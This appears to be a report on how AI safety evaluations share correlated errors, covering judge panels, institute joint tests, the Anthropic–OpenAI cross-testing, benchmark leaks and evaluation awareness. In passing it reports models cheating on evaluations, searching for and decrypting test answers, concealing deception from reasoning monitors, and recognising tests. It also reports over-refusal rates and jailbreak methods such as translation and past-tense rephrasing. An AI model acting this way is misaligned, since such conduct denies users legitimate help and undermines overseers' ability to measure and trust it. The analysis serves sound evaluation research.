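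The effect can be much larger for evaluators. Suppose that four-fifths of dangers are easy, and each evaluator misses them with probability 0.05, while the remaining fifth are hard, and each evaluator misses them with probability 0.8. The average is still 0.2, as in the earlier example, but the chance that all five evaluators miss a danger is now about 0.066, or one in 15, and nearly all of that comes from the hard dangers. This could happen even if the evaluators use different software and never speak to each other. For instance, a danger that emerges only after weeks of use would be hard to find for anyone who tests a model for a few days.

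Adding evaluators can even make a majority verdict worse. If more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, a larger group is more likely to produce a wrong majority. Eckhardt and Lee showed that reliability can therefore peak at some number of versions and then decline. Safety evaluators don't have to follow the majority. If one of them can demonstrate a dangerous ability, it hardly matters that the other four missed it, but this doesn't help when all five miss it.

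Eckhardt and Lee assumed that everyone finds the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered programmers who deliberately use different methods, so that inputs that are hard for one may be easy for another. This variety makes the programs less likely to fail together, and in theory can make joint failure less likely than if they failed independently. Similarly, an evaluator who studies a model's internal workings might do well on exactly the dangers that an evaluator who asks it questions would miss. If that conjecture is right, five different methods could be worth more than five teams using the same method.

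*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the same theory to software that AI models write and check. The chance that a flaw escapes both the builder and the checker is the product of their separate failure rates plus the covariance between them, which is positive when both tend to struggle with the same cases. Ghanem argues that standards for independent checking rely on separating organisations, and that this is no longer enough because two firms with separate staff, managers and budgets can license the same AI model and inherit its blind spots. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured this directly across building, defending and testing software.

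It is easy to assume, without noticing, that evaluators' errors are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an AI model that spots only 70% of laboratory hazards could still be a useful second check on a researcher who spots 80%. Multiplying the two miss rates, 0.3 and 0.2, gives a 6% chance that both miss a hazard. But if the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, the chance is 20% and the second check adds nothing. Radpour says that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors and warns that people who defer to an AI will repeat its mistakes. Still, the paper calculates all its projected gains by multiplying miss rates, which assumes independence.

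Data can't always settle whether independence is a safe assumption. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Safety evaluators have a related difficulty, because to estimate how often they all miss the same danger, they would need to know which dangers they had all missed.

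### Nine judges, about two votes

AI judges are easier to study, because researchers can give them thousands of questions with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common label as the right answer.

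The next step was to record where each judge went wrong and calculate the correlation, φ, between every two judges' errors. If two judges err on exactly the same questions, φ is 1, and if their errors are unrelated, it is 0. The average was 0.391. Kohli then used a formula from survey research to find the effective number of judges:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the actual number. The formula compares how much the average of k correlated votes would vary with how much the average of independent votes would vary. For nine judges, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The panel therefore carried about as much information as two independent judges. Five judges would already have supplied 1.96 effective votes, and no number of similar judges could supply more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

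The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time and its best member was right 71.8% of the time, so the other eight judges added almost no accuracy. In a simulation with independent judges who had the same individual weaknesses, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 questions, though fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. They were unanimous on 319 questions and wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

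Some obvious remedies failed. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the judges' answers more random, but the effective number barely moved. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. The cleverer ways of combining votes that worked reliably closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Choosing one judge from each family didn't help either, and the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. An evaluator who wants a varied panel would have to choose judges whose errors correlate weakly.

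The effective number can also make a panel look safer than it is. In the beta-factor example, two evaluators' misses have a correlation of only 0.08, so five evaluators count as 3.8 independent ones. But the chance that all five miss the danger is what we would expect from about 2.4 independent evaluators. The formula describes how much an average verdict varies, and a rare failure that hits every evaluator has little effect on that average, even though it may be the failure that matters for safety.

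### Do these results apply to safety tests?

Deciding whether one sentence implies another is a very different task from deciding whether an answer would help someone make a weapon. Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two answers from AI models. This is closer to what evaluators ask of a judge, and the effective number was again about two. But these were all classification tasks, and Kohli cautions that open-ended grading might produce different correlations. Safety evaluators often give their judges a detailed rubric, which could remove some shared mistakes or, if the rubric is faulty, create new ones. Newer models may also behave differently from the nine Kohli tested.

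Another problem is that many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so a judge could give a defensible answer that differed from the label most people chose. If all nine judges gave that answer, it would count as nine correlated errors. Kohli checked the 179 questions on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the effective number rose only to 2.67, so ambiguity cannot explain most of the result.

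Kohli attributes just 7% of the gap between the panel and independent judges to some questions being harder than others. This probably understates the role of difficulty, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and a question can be easy for people but hard for every AI model. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, difficulty for AI models could account for much of what Kohli counts as correlation. The practical problem is the same either way, but if certain questions cause it, evaluators could send those to people.

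Human annotators made correlated errors too. Ten of them were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent annotators, depending on the set of questions. By the same formula, this implies a correlation of 0.08 to 0.16, well below the 0.33 to 0.39 for the AI judges. The comparison favors the humans, because the majority of human labels defined the right answer. Kohli also estimated the human figures by drawing labels at random from the whole pool, which leaves out any tendency of particular annotators to make the same mistakes. Replacing AI judges with human experts would probably make evaluators more independent, but not fully independent.

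Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found shared errors across a much larger group of models. They analysed how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

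Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors, as expected. But a model from Google and one from the company Writer also gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An evaluator who used both as independent judges would have gained little more than by using one.

More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. If this continues, better judges will be less able to correct one another's errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, however, stronger models failed in ways less similar to other models than weaker ones did. Comparing shared errors with random choice also sets a demanding standard for multiple-choice questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. And if the official answer to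 a question is wrong, two models that both give the right one will appear to share an error, which would affect the most accurate models most.

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect a judge's scores by using one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The judge scored weaker models too high, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It scored stronger models too low, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Scores were often most inflated for weaker models from the judge's own family. In a safety test, this kind of error could let harmful answers through.

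Shared training data is a likely source of shared errors. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analysed mathematically what happens when several models learn from one dataset. Some errors come from randomness in training, so retraining can produce a model that avoids them. Others come from gaps in the data, which only more data can fix. If a loan dataset lacks a rare group of qualified borrowers, every model trained on it may reject the same qualified person, however many times a bank retrains. AI judges could likewise all miss a kind of harm that rarely appears in public text, though nobody has tested this for the judges that safety evaluators use.

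### Shared code in climate science

Climate scientists have dealt with a similar problem. Assessments often compare or average forecasts from climate models built by different research centres. The centres borrow code from each other, so a dozen forecasts may rest on far fewer separate attempts to represent clouds or oceans. Pennell and Reichler (2011), in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models*, compared the errors that 24 models made in simulating the twentieth-century climate and estimated that the 24 were equivalent to only about 7.5 to 9 independent models. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models' code and sorted the models into 12 main families. Models in the same family often produced similar results.

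The parallel with AI evaluation is closest where institutes run the same ready-made tests. A test's questions and scoring rules directly affect a safety verdict, just as the code for clouds directly affects a climate forecast. Counting the institutes that publish results would therefore overstate the number of independent verdicts. Researchers could estimate that number better by tracing where each institute's tasks, prompts and judges came from, as climate scientists have done with code, and then checking whether institutes with common sources make the same mistakes.

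## What happened when institutes and companies compared their tests

Members of the Network have tested the same models together three times, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models. These exercises show how particular mistakes came to light, which is the most direct evidence the field has on the benefits and drawbacks of shared practice. None of them was designed to measure how often evaluators make the same mistake.

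### Three scores for one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) presented this pilot as a trial of joint testing rather than an assessment of the model's safety. The institutes used public tests that they thought were probably too easy for the best models. Two of these were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage of text, including some that the passage doesn't answer.

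On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. Their first scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points.

| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1 score) | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
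| US | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

The institutes exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gaps to output parsing, the way a program picks the final answer out of the model's text, and to the limit on tokens, the pieces of text a model produces as it reasons. A model can solve a problem and still get no credit if it runs out of tokens before giving the answer, or gives it in a form the program doesn't recognise. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the debugging, so about three-fifths of the failures it first recorded came from the set-up.

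The Network concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect, and its members discussed settling their methods before testing begins. That is a reasonable lesson, but the institutes found the fault because their different methods produced different scores. If all three had run Singapore's original script, they would probably have reported about 90%, and outsiders would have taken the agreement as confirmation. Running the US script everywhere would have given the better figure, but nobody knew beforehand which script had the problem.

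The three institutes needed a shared test as well as different ways of working. They had given the same model the same problems in nearly the same way, so a gap of several points needed an explanation. If each had written its own mathematics questions, people could have attributed Singapore's low score to harder questions. The institutes also needed each other's code and logs to find the cause. An easy test probably helped too, because a score of 90% looks odd beside two scores around 95%. On a hard test with wide margins of error, evaluators might dismiss a gap of that size as noise.

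The SQuAD 2.0 scores differed for another reason. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much it mattered, and the US team spent extra time improving its prompt. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's, but the US changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. None of the three scores is wrong. The UK's is closer to what someone would get from a plain request, while the US's is closer to the best the model can do, which matters more when the ability is dangerous. If the institutes had agreed in advance to use the UK's prompt, they would all have reported about 73 and might never have learned that the model could do much better. They responded by reporting the range of scores from several prompting strategies.

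### Where people disagreed with AI judges

The pilot also included a test in fourteen languages, on which Llama did best in English. Only the US ran it, using English worked examples for every language, and the members decided that native speakers could make such tests fairer. They acted on this in the second exercise. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes how members translated or checked questions in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the questions and scored the answers with automated graders.

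The automated scores looked fairly consistent across languages, apart from outliers in categories such as privacy. Each member then had people review the answers in languages they knew well, and the reviewers found errors in the automated scoring, especially in Telugu, Farsi and other languages with less training data. It is unclear how common the errors were, because the Network gave no error rates and some languages had few reviewers. But anyone who had seen only the automated scores would have had little reason to suspect them.

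The third exercise measured the disagreement. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe how nine members, not including the US, tested AI agents in nine languages. Singapore ran two agents through 156 tasks per language. In some tasks a user asked for help with fraud or for someone's private information. In others the request was harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send money or data to an attacker. People and two AI judges, one large and one smaller, marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

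UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the larger judge disagreed with people in about 23% of cases on average and the smaller one in about 28%. Seah and colleagues give ranges across languages of 15–36% for the larger judge and 23–41% for the smaller. Some of the report's language appendices give higher rates. In Mandarin, the larger judge disagreed with people on 34% of fraud tasks and 52% of sensitive-information tasks, and the smaller judge on 45% and 65%. Part of the difference between the appendix and headline figures may come from attempts that people marked as impossible to assess. The headline figures exclude these attempts, while the Mandarin team lists them as one reason for its high rates.

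In most languages the judges were more lenient than people. One task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. When an agent started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it for going along with the request, but some judges passed it because it had not finished.

Overall scores can hide errors like these. Japan's team compared one judge's verdicts with its own on an agent's work in English. When the user was malicious, the judge passed 66% of attempts and people passed 49%. When the attack came through hidden instructions, the judge passed only 26% and people passed 66%. The two pass rates were equal on the remaining tasks, which were harmless. Converting these percentages back into counts gives 88 passes out of 156 for both the judge and the people. An evaluator who compared only overall pass rates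 would have found perfect agreement, even though the judge was far too generous about malicious users. Evaluators who check a judge against experts, as the NAAIMES guidance recommends, should therefore compare individual verdicts.

A second judge can help if it makes different mistakes. In Farsi, when the judges disagreed with people about sensitive information, the larger judge was usually too lenient and the smaller one was more often too strict. Reviewing every case where the two judges disagreed with each other would have caught some errors of both kinds. This is more encouraging than Kohli's finding that nine judges were about as useful as two, but it comes from one language and a small set of tasks.

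Human reviewers were not a perfect standard either. Australia and Japan both reviewed the English results, and for what appears to be the same agent on the same 25 harmless tasks, Australia reported a pass rate of 12% and Japan 28%. The difference is only four tasks, but these reviewers could compare notes in a common language. Seah and colleagues describe reviewers who disagreed about whether it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of an unclear rule.

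France's institute questioned the judges' instructions. The shared prompt told each judge to work out the kind of task, including whether the user was malicious, before deciding whether the agent had behaved safely. The evaluators already knew the kind of task because they had chosen it. France wrote a version without this step, which could remove one of the most common sources of disagreement. It tried the new prompt only as a proof of concept, on a different model, and the report gives no discrepancy rate for it. Still, the original prompt applied to every language, and its flaw was pointed out by a team willing to depart from it.

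The members also brought knowledge that one central team would probably have lacked. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including one that asked the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a link for resetting a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English but complied in Telugu, according to Canada's team, which reviewed the Telugu results. The institutes kept this kind of variety even though they ran all the tests on one shared software framework, Moonshot.

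### Faults in the hacking tests

The other half of the third exercise covered hacking. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly available models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on Intercode, a set of 79 easier challenges. For Cybench they used code from the US institute, although the US did not take part. The teams agreed on a baseline set-up with ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time.

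Changing the prompt had less effect than in the pilot. On Intercode, Model E solved 67.5% of tasks with the baseline prompt, and 62.0% and 62.8% with two versions that encouraged more structured reasoning. Model F solved 56.5% with the baseline, and 55.6% and 50.8% with the alternatives. The combined statistical analysis found no significant effect, and the teams had time to test only two alternatives. But both models scored lower with the structured prompts, and step-by-step reasoning was part of the US prompt that got the best score on SQuAD 2.0. A standard prompt based on that result might have slightly understated what these models could do.

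The test environment had larger problems. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of a fault, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. In one task, which both models failed ten times out of ten, the agent needed a file from the internet. Its virtual machine could not find the web address, though the researchers could open the file in an ordinary browser. The instructions for another task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

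A keyword match doesn't prove that the fault caused the failure, and the researchers thought that more capable models would probably have worked around most of these obstacles. Even so, such faults make a model look worse at hacking than it is, which is the dangerous way for a safety test to be wrong. The researchers found the faults by reading and searching transcripts. Comparing scores would not have exposed them if every team ran the same faulty task.

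The report also contains a smaller error, which UK AISI's summary repeats. The detailed results show that raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt Model E and barely affected Model F, but the report's key findings swap the two models. The error doesn't affect the institutes' advice to tune such settings for each model, but comparing the two official summaries would not have revealed it.

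### When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models

Unlike the institutes, the two companies made little attempt to align their methods. In June and July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed so that the tests could run. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results on 27 August. heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* points out that the methods differed so much that the results are hard to summarise. That is a drawback, but the differences also brought out weaknesses that either set of tests alone might have missed.

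The clearest case is o4-mini. OpenAI's main test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, disguised each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting rules. OpenAI found o4-mini generally robust. Anthropic had Claude-based agents hold long simulated conversations with each model, often in unusual settings. According to its *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help with misuse. Those three models gave detailed help with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. A developer with only OpenAI's jailbreak scores would have been too confident about o4-mini. OpenAI may already have known about the weakness, since it said Anthropic's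 findings on misuse broadly matched its own work on reducing harmful content.

The companies also reached opposite conclusions about which models refuse too much. On factual questions without web access, OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, far more often than o3 and o4-mini. In Anthropic's extreme scenarios, o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, about 4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rate was below 1%. Both results can be right, because admitting ignorance of a fact is different from refusing a legitimate task. If the field had adopted either company's measure as its standard refusal rate, it would have missed the problem the other company found.

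OpenAI also found that both Claude models were more vulnerable than o3 to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. In tests of deception, OpenAI read the models' written reasoning. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote that down plainly, but Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even as it deceived, which would make it harder for a monitor to catch. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in areas that OpenAI had not prioritised, including whistleblowing and what Anthropic called "bizarre behavior". OpenAI said that these unfamiliar scenarios were valuable. They address the choice of which harms to look for, where shared assumptions are hardest to notice.

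Running the tests on unfamiliar models also exposed flaws in the tests. OpenAI's automated grader handled blunt refusals well but often marked subtler responses as failures. When a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants, Opus 4 replied with lawful selection criteria, and the grader scored this as a successful jailbreak. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude. After reading many transcripts, OpenAI concluded that the grader caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models on this test. Anthropic reported similar problems with its own tests. It relied heavily on Claude models to score results, and most of its tests used a text-based format that may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

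Some tests were hardest for the models of the company that wrote them. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research on 13 scenarios for deceptive behaviour and developed almost all of them by looking for failures in its own smaller reasoning models, so the scenarios may miss weaknesses in other companies' models. OpenAI gave the same warning about conversations that its human testers had developed against particular models and then replayed to Claude. This is an argument against making any one company's test set the common standard, even if the test set is good.

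The companies also agreed on some things. In OpenAI's deception tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best overall, and Anthropic found o3 better aligned than Opus 4 in most respects. Because the two companies used different scenarios and different graders, their agreement is better evidence about o3 than two runs of the same benchmark would be. They could still have made the same mistake, since both relied on artificial situations.

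The exchange has not become routine. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the companies came close to a new agreement in 2026. They dropped it after reaching the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). That September, however, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving more work to outside evaluators, though *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) notes doubts about those evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

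Anthropic has publicly released Petri, its software for testing models in simulated conversations. The company uses Petri in follow-up research on harmful behaviour by AI agents, and wants other evaluators to be able to measure similar failures. Public release lets far more people test any company's models than a private exchange would. But if OpenAI tested Claude with Petri, it would find less that Anthropic didn't already know than it did with its own tests.

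### The case for common standards

Advocates of common standards make several arguments, and the results support some better than others.

Their best argument is that people can't compare models if evaluators use different methods. In the pilot, for example, one model scored anywhere from 73 to 83 on SQuAD 2.0 depending on who wrote the prompt. If the UK had tested one company's model and the US another's, the second could have scored nine points higher even if the models were equally good. Scores also vary by chance. In the hacking tests, Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F was similarly inconsistent on 45. Two evaluators who each ran the test once could get different scores from identical set-ups. A common rule on how many attempts to make and how to report uncertainty would prevent some false conclusions.

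Another argument for standardising tests is that it saves time. In the second exercise, members agreed on their prompts for the hacking tests before they started, and the Network says this shortened the review compared with the pilot, though some of the extra time in the pilot went into finding a real error. OpenAI said that more standardisation and better general-purpose testing software would make future exchanges easier, and named the US and UK institutes as bodies that could help. These claims are plausible, but they come from participants who did not publish how much time they saved.

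The evidence is mixed on whether common methods also reduce mistakes, as advocates expect. Shared logs and code helped three institutes find and fix a fault, and a well-maintained common tool would spare newcomers from repeating it. But the institutes noticed the fault only because they had separate set-ups, and the hacking tests show that teams can agree on a set-up and all inherit its bugs. Both the pilot and the company exchange support sharing records of how each evaluator did the work much more than they support making everyone work the same way.

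The results are also evidence against the claim that identical settings make a comparison fair. Temperature affected Models E and F differently, Anthropic's text format may have handicapped OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's grader was less accurate on Claude's style of refusal. A standard set-up can therefore favour some models over others. Evaluators could instead agree on how much effort to spend on each model and let the prompts and settings vary. That would make scores harder to reproduce from a short description, so evaluators would need to publish their settings in full.

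The evidence for clearer rubrics is stronger. After the second exercise, reviewers asked for more detailed definitions of a safe answer, and the third exercise had the same problem with borderline tasks. If two institutes disagree about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor, they can't tell whether their scores differ because of the model or because of the rule. A common rubric would remove that ambiguity, but it would also decide a question of values for everyone. An institute that disagreed with the rule could still score the same transcripts under its own rule and publish both results.

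## How developers and models adapt to a common test

If every institute and company judged models by the same score, developers would work to raise that score, and outsiders would gradually learn less from it about how a model behaves elsewhere. This can happen in four ways, none of which requires cheating: the questions leak into training data, developers tune their models for whatever the test measures, they release the version that happens to score best, or the models come to recognise the test.

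### Leaked questions

Developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code, so a benchmark's questions may end up in the training data if people post the benchmark online or build it from public material. Yu and colleagues warn that models may already have seen questions that evaluators meant to hold back. The risk grows as a benchmark becomes more popular, because more people copy and discuss it.

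How much a leak matters for safety depends on the test. A model that has seen the solution to a hacking challenge looks more dangerous than it is, which may waste evaluators' time but errs on the side of caution. The leak is more serious when a model has seen a list of forbidden requests with the correct refusals, because the model then looks safer than it is.

One of the best-documented cases involves a coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, so it is only an analogy for safety testing. Each problem is a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the model writes a fix that must pass tests it can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier version and kept 500. Scores on it became a standard figure in announcements of new models. Coding ability also had some bearing on safety decisions, since OpenAI's *Introducing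 SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes that ability as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for models that can act autonomously.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and leaks of benchmark material into training data.

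OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model couldn't solve reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that the description left out. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that o3 had struggled to solve. Even so, those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, which left little room for honest improvement over the best score at the time, 80.9%.

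The leaks became apparent when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, yet the model's written reasoning included both the parameter and the software release that introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed some in its questions, though OpenAI used another model to check for this in the worst cases. OpenAI did not estimate how much the leaks had raised any model's score.

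The faulty tests lowered scores while the leaks raised them, so each problem partly hid the other. Comparing companies' scores would not have exposed the leaks, because all three companies' models had seen some of the material. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommends a successor, SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder leaks. But OpenAI reports results on the public part of that benchmark, so leaks could become a problem again if everyone switches to it.

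Models can also look for answers during a test. According to the forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched for the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding information online, and tried to decrypt the evaluation data. Keeping the answers secret during training would not have been enough to prevent this.

### Tuning for the score

A developer who has never seen a test's questions can still train a model on similar ones. Yu and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a benchmark counts how often a model refuses harmful requests that arrive in a single English message, training on thousands of such requests will raise the score. Only some of the improvement will carry over to long conversations and other languages, and the score doesn't measure how much.

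When a test closely resembles the danger, developers who tune a model to pass it make the model safer, which is one of the main reasons to test. Tuning becomes a problem when the test leaves out part of the danger.

In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two bias and safety benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that programmers and most evaluators use. They asked each question three times in each setting, with web search on and off. Turning on search cut accuracy by up to eight percentage points. When the researchers repeated the questions without changing the setting, the model gave inconsistent answers to as many as 21% of them. It also refused some questions in one setting and answered them in another.

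Most evaluators use the API, but most of the public uses the website. A developer who tuned a model to score well on the API with search off could improve the published figure and leave much of the public's experience unchanged. Encarnación and colleagues don't show that OpenAI did this, and the difference between the website and the API was only two or three points. Still, a common test that fixed one setting would give developers less reason to look at the others.

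A model's safety score can rise when nobody has worked on its safety. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) is a review of about 100 critical studies of benchmarking, written for the European Commission's research centre. It cites evidence that scores on safety benchmarks often rise with a model's general ability. A company could then present a more capable model as a safer one, which critics call "safetywashing". The review also lists misaligned incentives and the gaming of results among the field's systemic flaws, but it covers AI benchmarks in general and includes no sources after 2024.

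Models sometimes appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its environment, so their score doesn't reflect the skill being tested. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the UK institute's capability evaluations.

### Choosing the best-scoring version

Scores can mislead even if no question leaks and nobody tunes for the test. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, gives each a safety test and releases the one with the highest score. Let the score of version i be

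Sᵢ = Tᵢ + Eᵢ,

where Tᵢ is its true safety and Eᵢ is the test's error. Suppose that true safety averages 70 points across versions with a standard deviation of 3, and that the error averages zero with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the scores have a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5.

The highest of 20 such scores lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning version scores about 79. It usually wins partly because it is safer than average and partly because the test's error favoured it. On average, true safety accounts for 3²/(3² + 4²), or 36%, of its lead over the mean, so its true safety is about 73, six points below its score. If a government required a true safety of 75, the winner would appear to pass comfortably but would typically fall short.

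| Versions tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true safety | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| 5 | 76 | 72 | 4 |
| 20 | 79 | 73 | 6 |
| 100 | 83 | 75 | 8 |

The developer has done nothing wrong here, and the model it released is somewhat safer than a version picked at random would have been. The mistake is to treat the winning score as if the developer had tested only one version. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how many versions a developer compares, how much they differ and how accurate the test is.

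Now suppose a government institute runs a second test on the winner, with different questions and a different grader. If the second test's error is independent of the first's, it is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, so the winner scores about 73 on average. The six-point drop reveals the overstatement. One result wouldn't prove much, since the second test also has errors, but a similar drop across several models would be hard to attribute to those errors.

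If the institute's test has the same error as the developer's, the winner scores 79 again, and the institute appears to confirm the result. If the two errors are only partly correlated, with correlation ρ and the same spread, the second test reveals (1 − ρ) × 6 points of the overstatement. That would be a little under four points if ρ were 0.39, the average Kohli found for errors among AI judges.

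Running the original test again would help only with errors that change from one run to the next. If the winning version did well because the questions happened to suit it, they will suit it again. A second test also loses its value if the developer starts using it to choose between versions, which is one argument for keeping some tests unpublished.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is, or may be, testing it. Apollo Research (2026) warns that people could be more likely to lose control of a model that has this awareness and can also deceive them.

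Needham and colleagues introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025 for a model's ability to tell tests from ordinary use. They asked nine leading models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from tests. The best result was 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model acted as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) extends this work with software that can check any Inspect-compatible benchmark, so evaluators could use it to find out how recognisable their shared tests are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found the ability grows with model size among open-weight models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research also found it in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

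UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 gives the same figure in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The two results don't conflict, because Anthropic used a stricter definition. It examined the model's internal workings and counted only the transcripts in which, according to a judge model, awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. Anthropic did not say whether that awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema,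 2026) argues that outsiders therefore can't tell how far to discount Anthropic's safety results.

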